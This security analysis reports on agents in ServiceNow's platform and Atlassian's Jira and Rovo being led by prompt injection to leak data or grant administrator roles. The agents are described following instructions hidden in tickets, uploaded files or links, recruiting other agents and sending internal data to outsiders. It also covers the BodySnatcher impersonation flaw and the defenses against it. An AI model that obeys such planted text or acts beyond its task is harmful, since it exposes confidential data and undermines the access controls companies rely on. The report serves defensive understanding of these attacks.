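Costello deployed two ready-made ServiceNow agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One reads incident tickets to categorise and summarise them. The other can read, create and update almost every type of ticket. He also created an ordinary user account that could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and used it to file a ticket whose description contained instructions for an agent.

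The administrator then ran the first agent on this ticket, a routine action. The agent treated the instructions as part of its task. It didn't have the tools to carry them out, so it enlisted the second agent, which opened a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read them.

The ordinary user wrote the text, but the administrator started the agent, so the administrator's rights applied throughout. Under delegated authority, ServiceNow's default, the first agent had those rights, and the second inherited them along with the task. The pair of agents acted as a confused deputy, using the administrator's rights to follow the ordinary user's instruction and return confidential data to that user.

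In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role and, where the platform could send email, got agents to email data out of the company. The role change is the worst of these outcomes because an attacker with the administrator role no longer needs an agent.

AppOmni considers an agent especially exposed to hidden instructions if it reads fields that someone other than its user filled in. Almost any agent on a service desk does this, including those that work in Atlassian's Jira and Confluence.

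### Why the access rules did not stop it

ServiceNow's access rules worked as intended. The ordinary user could not open the confidential ticket and never tried to. An agent running as the administrator read it and then updated another ticket, both of which the administrator was allowed to do. The ordinary user then opened their own ticket. Each step was permitted, but together they leaked the confidential contents. Rules of this kind check who is requesting a record, but not who prompted the request or where the contents go after they are read.

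Costello had also allowed only the administrator to start his two agents. This precaution is normally sensible, but here it meant that any agent reading the ticket in that channel would have administrator rights.

The rule David C passed on, which lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, would have stopped this attack too. But another drawback for a service desk is that an agent looking for a pattern across forty people's tickets could use only the rights all forty share, which might not include reading the tickets.

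### Why the injection filter did not stop it

ServiceNow's filter also uses a language model. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian*, the filter checks the inputs and outputs of the platform's AI features, and ServiceNow trained it on known attack techniques such as role play, persuasion and orders to ignore earlier instructions. The company warns that it may miss some attacks.

Costello had the filter's injection protection switched on throughout his tests, but AppOmni doesn't report whether he had set it to block attacks or only to log them. The filter may have failed to recognise the text, or it may have recognised it, logged it and let it through. The second explanation is quite possible, because in July 2025 ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* described blocking as an optional addition to logging.

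Hidden instructions are hard to recognise in a ticket. A ticket is itself a request for action, so instructions don't stand out as they might in a sales report. Any that get past the filter still reach an agent with the administrator's rights.

The filter's current default is unclear. By March 2026, ServiceNow had revised its configuration guide to list "block and log" as the default for most features. The exceptions include any features a customer has built. ServiceNow's overview of the filter, also dated March 2026, still lists logging as the default and advises customers to study the logs for a while before turning on blocking. Customers would do better to check their own settings than to rely on either document.

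### Three defaults that let agents find each other

ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* (October 2025) describes a central component called the Orchestrator. When an agent has difficulty with a task, it calls the Orchestrator, which searches for another agent that can do it. AppOmni calls this agent discovery and names three conditions for it, all of which ServiceNow's default settings met.

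Agent discovery requires a language model that supports it. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and an OpenAI model hosted on Microsoft's Azure, and both supported discovery. The agents must also belong to the same team. When a customer deployed several agents to the same chat assistant, ServiceNow automatically put them in one team, and AppOmni thinks customers often didn't realise this. Finally, the agents must be marked as discoverable, a setting ServiceNow switched on whenever someone published an agent.

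An administrator could easily have misunderstood that last setting. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* (May 2025) describes "Discoverable" as letting the chat assistant call on the agent when a user's message matches it, and doesn't mention other agents. If this is the setting Costello means, an administrator could have read the documentation carefully and still not known that it let agents recruit each other.

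Discovery undermines least privilege. The agent that categorises incidents had no tool of its own for copying one ticket into another, so a security reviewer looking at it alone would probably have approved it, but discovery let it call on every tool in its team. The same trick could work on a single agent that both reads and edits tickets, so the three defaults are not the root of the problem, but they extend it to agents that look harmless.

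AppOmni acknowledges a fourth condition, which it doesn't list among the three defaults: these attacks succeed only if the powerful tools run without anyone's confirmation. *AiAgent*, ServiceNow's instructions for developers, gives "copilot" rather than "autopilot" as the starting mode for a new tool. It doesn't define those words, which presumably mean the same as they do for the first-level agent. AppOmni doesn't mention how ServiceNow had configured the tools of its ready-made record-editing agent. ServiceNow bears more of the blame if those tools were autonomous from the start than if Costello made them so.

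### Supervising tools and separating teams

AppOmni's first remedy is supervised execution for any tool that can change records or send email. In Costello's test, this would have required an administrator who had asked for help with one ticket to confirm an edit that put another ticket's contents into it. An attentive person might well have refused, but people may not read such requests carefully. ServiceNow agrees with the principle and wrote in 2025 that "even the best-designed AI agents need supervision".

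Customers have to choose supervision for each tool separately, and an agent can have up to 20 tools by default. Another setting makes all of an agent's tools run autonomously, including those the customer chose to supervise. ServiceNow leaves this override off by default, and AppOmni advises customers to make sure it stays off.

The second remedy is to split the agents into teams that each handle only one kind of task. The categorising agent would then have found no agent able to edit records when it looked for help. AppOmni concedes that hidden text could still divert an agent from its task, but the damage would be limited to what that team's tools can do.

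Separate teams seem more reliable than supervision, because they don't depend on an administrator noticing something odd. They are also less convenient, since discovery is meant to let agents help with work nobody planned for. Supervision is still necessary within a team that both reads tickets and changes records. Customers who want neither remedy can stop Virtual Agent, the employee-facing chat assistant, from using agents, but it will then only answer questions.

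AppOmni also recommends monitoring agents for behaviour that departs from their original task, and it sells a product, AgentGuard, that does this. AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard on November 19, the same month it published the finding, and Costello writes that he built it. This is a reason to be careful with his broader claims. He told The Hacker News that organisations not closely examining their configurations are "likely already at risk", but gave no figures for how many had agents with powerful, unsupervised tools. The commercial interest matters less for the finding itself, because ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour and the two main remedies don't require AppOmni's product.

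### Whose responsibility the defaults are

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation to clarify the risks of these settings. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* (January 2026) also reports that ServiceNow confirmed these were intentional design choices.

No published account identifies the passages that ServiceNow changed. ServiceNow's *Add a tool to an AI agent*, dated July 31, 2025, recommended supervised mode for sensitive actions before AppOmni published. But Costello had contacted ServiceNow earlier in the year, so the advice could have been part of the change. The advice refers only to an agent "not executing as expected", which a reader would more likely take to mean a malfunction than an attack.

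ServiceNow's position is defensible. No component malfunctioned, and no account read anything it wasn't authorized to read. Customers differ in what they want agents to do, and only they know which of their tickets are confidential. They also have to activate ServiceNow's standard agent workflows before using them. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (April 2026) promises that agents operate securely "within the boundaries you define", which makes customers responsible for defining those boundaries well.

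However, customers did not define these boundaries. ServiceNow grouped the agents and marked them discoverable, and AppOmni reports that most users and even administrators don't know that the components behind discovery exist. A safer default would also protect customers who don't read the documentation. A configuration weakness can still be serious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives design and configuration risks their own heading, alongside privilege risks. *ServiceNow AI Agents Security Risks*, by another security vendor, Adversa AI, similarly finds useful controls in the platform but also gaps in the default configuration that customers have to close deliberately.

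ServiceNow already uses a cautious default for third-party agents in its *Data Discovery policy and job manager AI agent*, where their access is off until the customer allows it. Administrators could just as easily opt in to discovery between their company's own agents. Some would turn it on everywhere without much thought, but they would at least have made a decision. The critics therefore have the better argument on grouping and discoverability. ServiceNow's defence is stronger for unsupervised tools, provided the customer removed the supervision.

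### What has changed since

ServiceNow does not appear to have changed the three defaults. Its *Now Assist AI agents release notes* for the Zurich version, which run to the ninth patch, list no change to discovery, automatic teams or the discoverable setting. The product is now called Otto, and ServiceNow's *Set up AI agents* (September 2026) lists an OpenAI model as the default for coordinating agents. Administrators must select which chat assistants may use an agent, according to ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent*, but this does not separate two agents assigned to the same assistant.

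A mid-2026 post on ServiceNow's forum, *How to invoke one AI Agent from another AI Agent*, is weak evidence to the contrary. A customer complained that written instructions did not get one agent to call another in Virtual Agent. ServiceNow may have limited which agents can discover each other, or the customer may have set something up wrongly.

The most relevant improvement limits an agent's rights. ServiceNow employee Victor Chen reports that since December 2025, anyone configuring an agent that runs as its user must list which of the user's roles it may inherit. ServiceNow has not linked this to AppOmni's finding, which was published a month earlier. Leaving the administrator role off the list should prevent an agent from making an attacker an administrator. The list is less certain to stop an agent from copying a confidential ticket, because an agent that categorises everyone's tickets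 needs a role that can read them. Chen explains that a limit on a workflow also applies to the agents and tools inside it, but does not say whether a limit on one agent applies to another that it finds through discovery. Administrators with the right access can also waive the requirement, although ServiceNow advises against this in *Define security controls for an AI agent*.

In a second change, ServiceNow now blocks everyone from starting an agent on newly activated systems until the customer writes a rule that allows it. This would not have helped in Costello's test, because the person who started the agent was the only one supposed to start it.

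No real attack of this kind on ServiceNow customers appears to have become public. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of safety information about agents, lists AppOmni's finding as risk research, not as an incident. ServiceNow's statement that it had no evidence of exploitation was about a different flaw, which let outsiders impersonate users.

The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring, because a victim might not notice one. The administrator may still get the summary they asked for, and the stolen text ends up in a ticket that few people have reason to open. Companies can look for attacks by comparing what people asked their agents to do with the tools the agents used. ServiceNow keeps records of tool use for 13 months, so evidence of any attack in the weeks after AppOmni published will soon begin to expire.

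## Data leaks through Atlassian's ticket and document assistants

In AppOmni's ServiceNow test, the attacker already had an account at the company. Many service desks also take tickets from customers, suppliers and strangers, so an AI tool that reads the queue processes text written by outsiders. Researchers have shown the consequences in products from Atlassian, an Australian software company that makes the ticketing platform Jira Service Management and the document storage platform Confluence.

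### A ticket from outside the company

In May 2025 Atlassian launched a server that lets outside AI tools work with its products. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to data and tools. Anthropic introduced the standard in November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. Support staff can use the server to have a model such as Anthropic's Claude summarise or reply to a Jira ticket.

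A month later, *Cato CTRL Threat Research* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), from the network security company Cato Networks, showed how an outsider could exploit this. The outsider submits a support ticket containing instructions for a model. When a support engineer uses Claude to process the ticket, the model follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions, collects internal data and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The outsider never connects to Atlassian's server. Because one tool can both read and write, the attack doesn't require one agent to enlist another, as the attack in the ServiceNow test did.

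Waizel and colleagues also outline an attack they did not carry out. In it, criminals take over a business partner's email account and file a request whose hidden instructions add a comment to every open Jira issue. The comment links to a malicious page, and staff click the link because it looks like internal news.

An ordinary web search turned up many companies' service portals, which the researchers regard as potential targets. This is weak evidence of how many companies are vulnerable, because the attack also requires someone inside the company to process outsiders' tickets using an AI tool with write access. The researchers' claim that the risk is "about a pattern" rather than one vendor has better support. According to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025), Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs showed in August 2025 that hidden instructions arriving through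 a Jira connection could compromise Cursor, a coding assistant.

### The lethal trifecta

Three days before Cato published, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. In a short post also titled *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, Willison (2025) called Cato's demonstration a classic case of this pattern. Atlassian's server could read internal records, take in tickets from the public and post replies that the public could see.

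The ServiceNow attack also fits. The data never left the platform, but "outside" here means anywhere someone without rights to the data can read it.

Removing any one of the tool's three abilities would have stopped the leak in Cato's demonstration. If the engineer's tool did not read outsiders' tickets, the malicious instructions would never reach the model. A service desk can't restrict this much, because its job is to read tickets, and limiting the tool to employees' tickets would not have stopped the attacker in the ServiceNow test. If the tool could read only the ticket in question and published help articles, the model might follow the instructions but would find nothing secret. However, the engineer could no longer use the tool to draw on past incidents and internal notes. If the tool could not write anything an outsider can read, the data would stay inside the company, but the engineer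 would have to send the reply by hand.

Of the three conditions, Willison considers the route by which data gets out the easiest to remove without making the tool much less useful. For Atlassian's server, he recommended that a person confirm any reply that an attacker might see. Cato's advice to block or flag calls that create or edit records also addresses how data gets out, though Cato sells the product that would do this.

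Requiring a person to approve an agent's action is a weaker safeguard than removing the agent's ability to take it. Willison's blog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Each of 1,053 paid developers received one clearly dangerous approval request during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. A support engineer might be more careful about approving a reply that contains another customer's data, but probably not after approving fifty harmless replies.

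Anthropic also offers the best evidence that the trifecta may become less dangerous. In a test it commissioned, none of 720 indirect prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in its coding tool. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Even if those attempts were representative of real attacks, zero successes in 720 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, which matters because an outsider can file many tickets. Better models make the attack harder, but a tool that can't send data out prevents leaks even when an injection succeeds.

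Blocking outgoing data doesn't prevent other kinds of damage. The comments in Cato's second scenario would still appear on every issue. OpenAI similarly warns that hidden instructions can still make an answer wrong in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting from June 2026 that limits outgoing requests.

### Two ways to make Rovo leak

Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for searching, answering questions and carrying out tasks across Jira, Confluence and other products. In August 2026, two security companies separately published ways to make it send private data to an outside server.

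Varonis put the instructions in a link that opened Rovo's chat. When a signed-in employee clicked the link, Rovo treated the instructions as the employee's own request and followed them without showing a warning or asking for confirmation. According to Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), the data left through a built-in research agent, which could browse public websites by itself and send internal data to one of them. The researchers extracted Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content that included personal data, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that the records left behind looked like those of ordinary research.

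This flaw is more like Meta's missing check than like hidden text in a ticket. The link put the attacker's text where the employee normally types, so the model had little to distinguish it from the employee's own request. Ordinary code could have required the employee to confirm the text before the model processed it.

*Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security problems, describes an attack that uses an uploaded file. An employee uploads a document containing hidden text and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as asked, but also sends what it finds to the attacker's website, without needing anyone's approval. An employee who reopens the chat later sees sensible suggestions for the tickets and no trace of the leak.

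PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", which The Hacker News (2026) considers inexact because the employee must give Rovo the file and ask it for something. The difference could be small on a service desk. PromptArmor lists support tickets among the other places where the text could be hidden, and Rovo would read those tickets when staff asked about the queue, without anyone uploading a file. However, PromptArmor demonstrated the attack only with an uploaded file.

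The attack worked even with Rovo's web search switched off for the whole organisation. According to PromptArmor, the setting disabled searching but left Rovo with the tool that opens web pages, and nothing checked whether Rovo had composed the address itself. An address can carry data to whoever runs the site, so administrators could not rely on the setting to prevent leaks. No one else appears to have reproduced this part of the finding.

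Anthropic's Claude chat has the kind of check that Rovo lacked, but an exception made it possible to bypass. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had used the exception for links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception.

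Some of Atlassian's customers had heard that Rovo was immune to hidden instructions in files. In April 2026 Valeri Colon, a volunteer on Atlassian's community forum, wrote in *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* (Colon, 2026) that such instructions could not trick Rovo into ignoring its safety rules, because it handles them "as data—not commands". No language model can guarantee that separation. Colon also wrote that Rovo would not show users anything they lacked permission to see. Neither finding contradicts this, but the attacks didn't need Rovo to break that rule.

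### How connectors widen the reach

Rovo can leak much more than what is in a ticket queue because its connectors link it to other companies' products. Atlassian's *Third-party connectors* says these links supply Rovo's search, chat and agents. Atlassian lists SharePoint, Slack, Workday and ServiceNow tickets among the more than 50 connectors.

An employee's assistant may have this reach even if the employee never asked for it. Atlassian's *Connect SharePoint to Teamwork Graph* describes an optional setting that shows people SharePoint results even if they haven't connected a Microsoft account, subject to permissions copied from Microsoft. Atlassian's *Outlook Mail* explains that Rovo searches the inbox live and that Atlassian does not store the messages. That reduces the risk from a breach at Atlassian, but an attacker's instructions could still make Rovo search the same inbox.

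David Cross, Atlassian's chief information security officer, promises in *New 'Rovo: Atlassian's Secure AI Architecture Whitepaper v2'* that Rovo always respects its user's permissions. This arrangement, called delegated authority, remained in force during both attacks, so each could expose only what one person could open.

As in the ServiceNow test, though, permissions did not control where the data went next. Suppose the finance director, who approves access to the budget folder, has SharePoint connected to Rovo and uploads a file with hidden instructions. Rovo could then send the budget out of the company without anyone requesting access to the folder. Most employees can also open far more files than they ever look at, including those in old folders that someone shared too widely. Rovo can search all of these files at once, while an intruder would have to look through them manually.

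Connectors also bring in untrusted text. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send them a message, so an email connector supplies two parts of the trifecta by itself. With the ServiceNow connector, instructions planted in one vendor's tickets might steer another vendor's assistant, though no one appears to have demonstrated this.

Rovo has so many connections that blocking the routes by which data leaves may no longer be the easiest defense. A company can list the places where a ticketing tool may post replies, but it would struggle to do the same for an assistant with dozens of connected products. Earlier research by Varonis found that data could escape through trusted services and the user's browser, even when the assistant had no internet access of its own. Varonis recommends disconnecting unused products and preventing Rovo from accessing legal, personnel and finance material.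 This makes Rovo less useful to those departments, but the company doesn't have to find every route out to protect the data.

### Repairs and Atlassian's response

Atlassian took eight months to fix the flaw that Varonis found. A researcher using the name loacker gives the dates in *One-Click Data Exfiltration* (2026), the public record on Bugcrowd, where companies receive and reward reports of flaws. Atlassian received the report on November 4, 2025, and accepted it and paid $6,000 on January 6, 2026. It fixed the flaw on its own servers on July 8, so customers had nothing to install, and the researcher confirmed that the fix worked. Varonis published a month later.

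PromptArmor reported its attack on May 23, 2026, and Atlassian thanked it two days later. PromptArmor followed up in June and July, heard nothing more, and published on August 5, stating that Rovo was still vulnerable. The July repair stopped links from running an attacker's instructions, but would not obviously stop an attack through an uploaded file. On August 8, The Hacker News could not confirm that Atlassian had fixed the file attack, and no later confirmation appears to be public. PromptArmor demonstrated a leak, but it is unknown whether the method still works.

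Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* now describes separate switches for searching the web and opening public pages, both on by default. Turning off the second might block the route PromptArmor used to extract data, but Atlassian doesn't claim this and warns that connected tools may stay available.

Atlassian told SecurityWeek that it was working with customers on protective controls and investing in further solutions. It described prompt injection as a problem for AI systems "across the industry" and pointed out that a user has to give Rovo the harmful content. It compared the attack to phishing and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. The comparison fits Varonis's link reasonably well, but the advice is hard to follow on a service desk, where staff have to read tickets from people they cannot vouch for.

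It is unclear whether Atlassian changed anything in response to Cato. Willison doubted it could do much, since he considers any server with all three parts of the trifecta insecure by design. In an undated note on MCP, Atlassian tells customers that using such tools is "a customer-elected action", concedes that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and suggests precautions. The point about customer choice has some merit for MCP, since customers do choose to connect an outside model. It is much weaker for Rovo, which Atlassian turns on by default for its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans.

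All three attacks were researchers' demonstrations, and no real use of them appears to have become public. The Hacker News cautions that the absence of such evidence in the two Rovo reports does not prove that nobody tried, and a victim would have seen little. Criminals do pay attention to Atlassian's products. *Attackers Target Critical Atlassian Vulnerability Within Hours of PoC Publication* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 they began targeting an unrelated, non-AI flaw in self-hosted versions within hours of someone publishing a working method. Varonis's link had stopped working a month before the company published its report, but PromptArmor published a method that, as far as it knew, still worked.

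## The ServiceNow flaw that let outsiders act as any user

The hidden-instruction attacks on ServiceNow and Atlassian only worked if an employee did something, such as asking for a summary or clicking a link. In October 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni found a ServiceNow flaw that required no action by an employee. An outsider who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee and then use a built-in agent to create an administrator account. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-12420.

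AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* dates the report of the flaw to October 23, 2025. On October 30, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts and emailed customers. Customers who run the software on their own servers had to install the fix themselves. MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on January 12 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to CyberScoop, ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. The US agency CISA also recorded no exploitation.

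### A shared credential and an email address

Employees can message Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chat assistant, from other programs such as Slack or Microsoft Teams. ServiceNow has to check that each message comes from an approved program and work out which employee wrote it. To show that it is approved, the program presents a credential, a kind of password. ServiceNow then links the writer to an employee's account, and the rest of the conversation runs with that account's rights.

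ServiceNow later added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own, but both checks on them were weak. It gave every customer the same credential, so anyone who learned it could use it at any company where the connections were active. The linking step then accepted an email address as proof of identity, without a password or second factor. Work email addresses are rarely secret, and even Clorox's fallback questions for its help desk required more than an email address.

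Costello thought these two mistakes were fairly low-risk by themselves, since a scripted chatbot can do little for an impostor. At some companies the chatbot could pass the conversation to staff, so the impostor could write to the service desk as a trusted employee and ask for a new account. But the staff's replies went to a preset address that the impostor did not control. Costello may underrate this danger, because staff have little reason to question a message that appears to come from an administrator.

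### What the agent added

ServiceNow supplied example agents with its AI agent application, and one of them could create records almost anywhere on the platform. ServiceNow stores user accounts and their role assignments as records, so this agent could create an administrator account. In his demonstration, Costello impersonated an existing administrator and had the agent create a new administrator account. He then set its password through the ordinary self-service reset and logged in.

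The attack worked even if the customer had never used the agent. Costello found that an agent could run outside testing as long as it was active and the user had permission to run it. Impersonating an administrator also gave the attacker that permission. According to AppOmni, people had generally believed that someone first had to deploy the agent to a suitable chat channel.

The tool that created the records was in supervised mode, so the agent asked for confirmation before each change. But it asked Costello, the impostor it was talking to, who could confirm without seeing the question. Supervised execution can catch an agent that has misunderstood an honest user or followed hidden text in a ticket, but it doesn't help when the attacker is the one confirming. To stop an impostor, the request for confirmation has to go to someone else, or to the real employee through a separate channel, such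 as a call-back.

Costello told TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers were at risk because they all received this agent by default. But in his own write-up, he explained that the agent came with the AI agent application. Customers who had not installed that application would not have had the agent.

An attack would also have been hard to recognise afterwards. Costello said conversation logs don't show whether the user who started a conversation was an impostor, so the real administrator's name would have appeared in the log. He advises investigators to check whether the request came from the administrator's usual network address and whether the agent created accounts with outside email addresses. The lack of known exploitation is less reassuring because companies that checked only the conversations could have missed an attack. But ServiceNow fixed most hosted systems ten weeks before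 it announced the flaw, so criminals could not have used the method in the announcement against those systems.

### An AI vulnerability or a login failure

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". Snyk, a software security company, takes the opposite view in *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations* (2026), under the heading "The issue wasn't the AI model". It attributes the flaw to familiar mistakes, including a credential written into the product and a failure to verify identity, and argues that the agent amplified them. Like AppOmni, Snyk has a commercial interest, since it sells tools that look for both ordinary software flaws and AI-specific ones.

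Snyk is right about the cause. The agent did what it would have done for a real administrator, and nobody had to trick the model with hidden text. A model more resistant to prompt injection would probably have made no difference, because administrators routinely create accounts.

The agent added to the damage the login failure could cause. An attacker who steals an administrator's password can log in and create accounts by hand, without an agent, but BodySnatcher only let the attacker send messages. A scripted chatbot could have done little with those messages, but the agent turned them into changes across the platform. Costello told TechInformed that the more agents a company has built for powerful or sensitive actions, the more an attacker can do. By the same reasoning, an agent that could only add readers to one budget folder would have exposed little beyond that folder.

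ServiceNow's classification of the flaw also points to the agent's excessive rights. In the CVE record, ServiceNow listed the flaw under "execution with unnecessary privileges" rather than faulty logins. TechInformed, citing MITRE's definition, explains that extra privileges can make the effects of other weaknesses worse. The label is slightly odd for an attack that began with a failed identity check, and the record's description doesn't mention the example agent. Still, the label fits what happened better than either slogan does. AppOmni's first takeaway is also that agents "significantly amplify the impact of traditional security flaws", so the two companies disagree more about terminology than about the facts.

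AppOmni's claim that this was the most severe AI vulnerability is harder to defend. AppOmni doesn't compare the flaw with others, and unlike the Instagram takeovers a few months later, it has no known victims.

### Closing the route and retiring unused agents

ServiceNow replaced the shared credential and removed the example agent. AppOmni considers these "point-in-time fixes", because customers can build equally powerful agents and connect outside programs just as carelessly.

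AppOmni's first recommendation is to require MFA whenever someone links an outside chat identity to an employee's account. This would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation stage, even with the credential exposed, because the attacker would have lacked the employee's second factor. Administrators must both turn on the setting and make sure the script that links the accounts carries out the check. A company that changes only the setting may wrongly believe it is protected. AppOmni prefers authenticator apps to codes sent by text message.

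AppOmni also recommends that someone approve each agent before it goes live. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, a product for overseeing a company's AI systems, can require this approval from a designated "AI steward". Snyk quotes Costello comparing the process to reviewing code before it goes into a product. The review has to cover vendors' agents as well as the company's own, because the dangerous agent in BodySnatcher came from ServiceNow. The reviewer should also consider what an impostor could do with the agent. An agent that can create any kind of record may look reasonable if only administrators can start it, but much less so if someone might be able to pose as an administrator.

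The remaining recommendation is to retire unused agents. Companies already close the accounts of employees who leave, and an unused agent left active poses a risk similar to that of an account left open. When a flaw like this one appears, Costello told TechInformed, every agent, including an unused one, "becomes a potential weapon that can be used against the organization". Retiring these agents also causes little disruption, since nobody depends on them. AI Control Tower flags agents unused for more than 90 days, and administrators can then deactivate or delete them.

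Ninety days is a long time to leave a powerful agent active after a failed trial, yet a seasonal agent may still be needed after going unused for longer. A company could instead give each agent an owner and an end date when approving it, and switch off example agents as soon as it installs them. For the agents it keeps, the most important safeguard is limiting their rights.

### Flaws in the platform underneath

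Attackers could exploit BodySnatcher through a connection built for agents. In 2026 ServiceNow disclosed other serious flaws that did not depend on an agent, although its advisories call the product the "AI Platform".

The first flaw, which became public in June, let people request and receive data from part of the platform without logging in. TechRadar's *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* (2026) reports that it mainly affected customers on the Australia release, along with some on older releases who had changed certain settings. ServiceNow confirmed that someone had successfully queried data at some customers, but did not disclose how many customers or what kinds of data were involved. It traced the activity back to June 2 and restricted access on June 5. According to TechInformed, it had received a confidential report of a similar issue on April 22, just over six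 weeks earlier.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. TechRadar refers to cybercriminals, whereas ServiceNow believes it was security researchers or customers doing their own research. The researchers ServiceNow contacted said they had wanted only to report the flaw for a reward and had kept no data. Cory Michal, AppOmni's security chief, agreed that researchers were involved but thought it too early to call all the activity harmless, because at least one system linked to it also appeared to have targeted other companies' cloud products. He advised customers to search their logs, ideally for the previous 90 days, which is safer than following TechRadar's advice that customers without a support case from ServiceNow can consider their data safe. Customers whose tickets contained passwords or access tokens also need to replace them, because copied ones may still work despite the June 5 repair.

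In July ServiceNow disclosed a flaw in its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep small pieces of code from affecting the rest of the platform. The flaw could in certain circumstances let someone without a login run code on the platform, according to *CVE-2026-6875* (2026), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The security company Searchlight Cyber had reported the flaw on April 1, and Security Affairs' *Attackers Exploit Critical ServiceNow RCE Flaw CVE-2026-6875* reports that ServiceNow protected its cloud systems within 24 hours. Searchlight published the technical details on July 14. Four days later, according to SecurityWeek, the threat intelligence firm Defused reported seeing the flaw exploited.

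Defused first said the method differed slightly from Searchlight's, then corrected itself and said the two matched. The correction means someone was using the published method, but it doesn't show who or whether they broke into any company. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that the activity involved systems it hosts. Customers running their own servers were at greater risk, because anyone who took longer than four days to install the patch was exposed to a method already in use.

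ServiceNow disclosed four more flaws on August 27 and rated three of them at the maximum severity of 10.0, according to The Hacker News' *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (2026). Without logging in, an attacker could in certain circumstances run code, gain higher rights or send commands directly to the database. ServiceNow's description of one of them, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-18885* (2026), mentions no known malicious exploitation. The next advisory, on September 24, covered five flaws, including two rated 9.3 that also required no login, according to Security NEXT's *「ServiceNow AI Platform」にSQLiなど複数脆弱性* (2026). One gave access to the database, and the other let an outsider extract data and gain higher rights.

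ServiceNow rated BodySnatcher and the three August flaws the same for ease of attack and potential harm. BodySnatcher's overall severity score is lower because it also reflects that the known exploit was only a proof of concept. An outsider could therefore do comparable damage with or without an agent.

These flaws matter to a company that uses agents because many of the agents' controls are stored on the platform. Suppose an agent may grant access to the finance department's budget folder only after the finance director approves. If the approval is a record in ServiceNow, an attacker who can write to the database could forge it. The agent would treat the forged approval as valid and grant access, and the log would show that it had followed the rules. An attacker with enough control could also change the agent's instructions, the list of roles it may inherit or the setting that requires supervision.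 No published account describes such an attack, but the August flaws were the kind that could have allowed one.

A company can reduce this dependence by keeping some checks outside ServiceNow. The finance director could confirm access to the budget folder directly through the identity provider, so that a forged record in ServiceNow would not be enough. Investigators could use a copy of the logs kept on a separate system, which the attacker could not edit from within ServiceNow. The identity provider can also have flaws, as Microsoft's administrator role for agent identities showed, but an attacker would have to defeat both systems to get into the folder.

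## Microsoft's administrator role for agent identities

If a finance director confirms access to a budget folder through the identity provider, the company is relying on the accounts and roles stored there. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, now has a type of account for agents and an administrator role for managing them. In February 2026, researchers found that anyone with this role could also take control of accounts unrelated to agents.

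### Accounts for applications and agents

In Entra, a service principal is an application's account within one company's directory. A backup program, for example, logs in through its service principal, and administrators use the same account to record what the program may read and change. A service principal can hold roles and permissions much as an employee's account can, but it logs in with a stored secret or certificate, so no person has to be present. Some service principals have very broad rights because companies use them to run automated jobs and security tools.

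Agents can log in through such accounts or through ordinary user accounts, but Microsoft considers neither ideal because agents make their own decisions and can behave unpredictably. Companies were also losing track of their agents. Simons (2025) introduced the new accounts in May in *Announcing Microsoft Entra Agent ID* and wrote that many customers had raised this problem. In November, Microsoft added that few organisations knew how many agents they had during the first preview.

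An agent identity in Entra is a special kind of service principal, the account type that applications use. Developers create it from a template that Microsoft calls a blueprint. An agent that needs a mailbox can have a second account resembling an employee's. Reusing existing account types let Microsoft extend its login rules, risk detection and logs to agents, and let customers manage agents in a system they already knew. But agents' accounts are now so similar to other applications' accounts that Entra has to check which kind an account is whenever a permission should cover only agents.

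### What the accounts should improve

Giving each agent its own account, rather than a shared service account, makes it possible to tell which agent made a change. However, according to Microsoft, Entra's audit logs don't mark agents by default. An agent's actions appear as those of a service principal or, if it used its employee-like account, as those of a user. In the budget folder example, the log would identify the account that gave the marketing employee access, but investigators might have to look up the account to learn that it belonged to an agent. The separate sign-in log can be filtered for agents.

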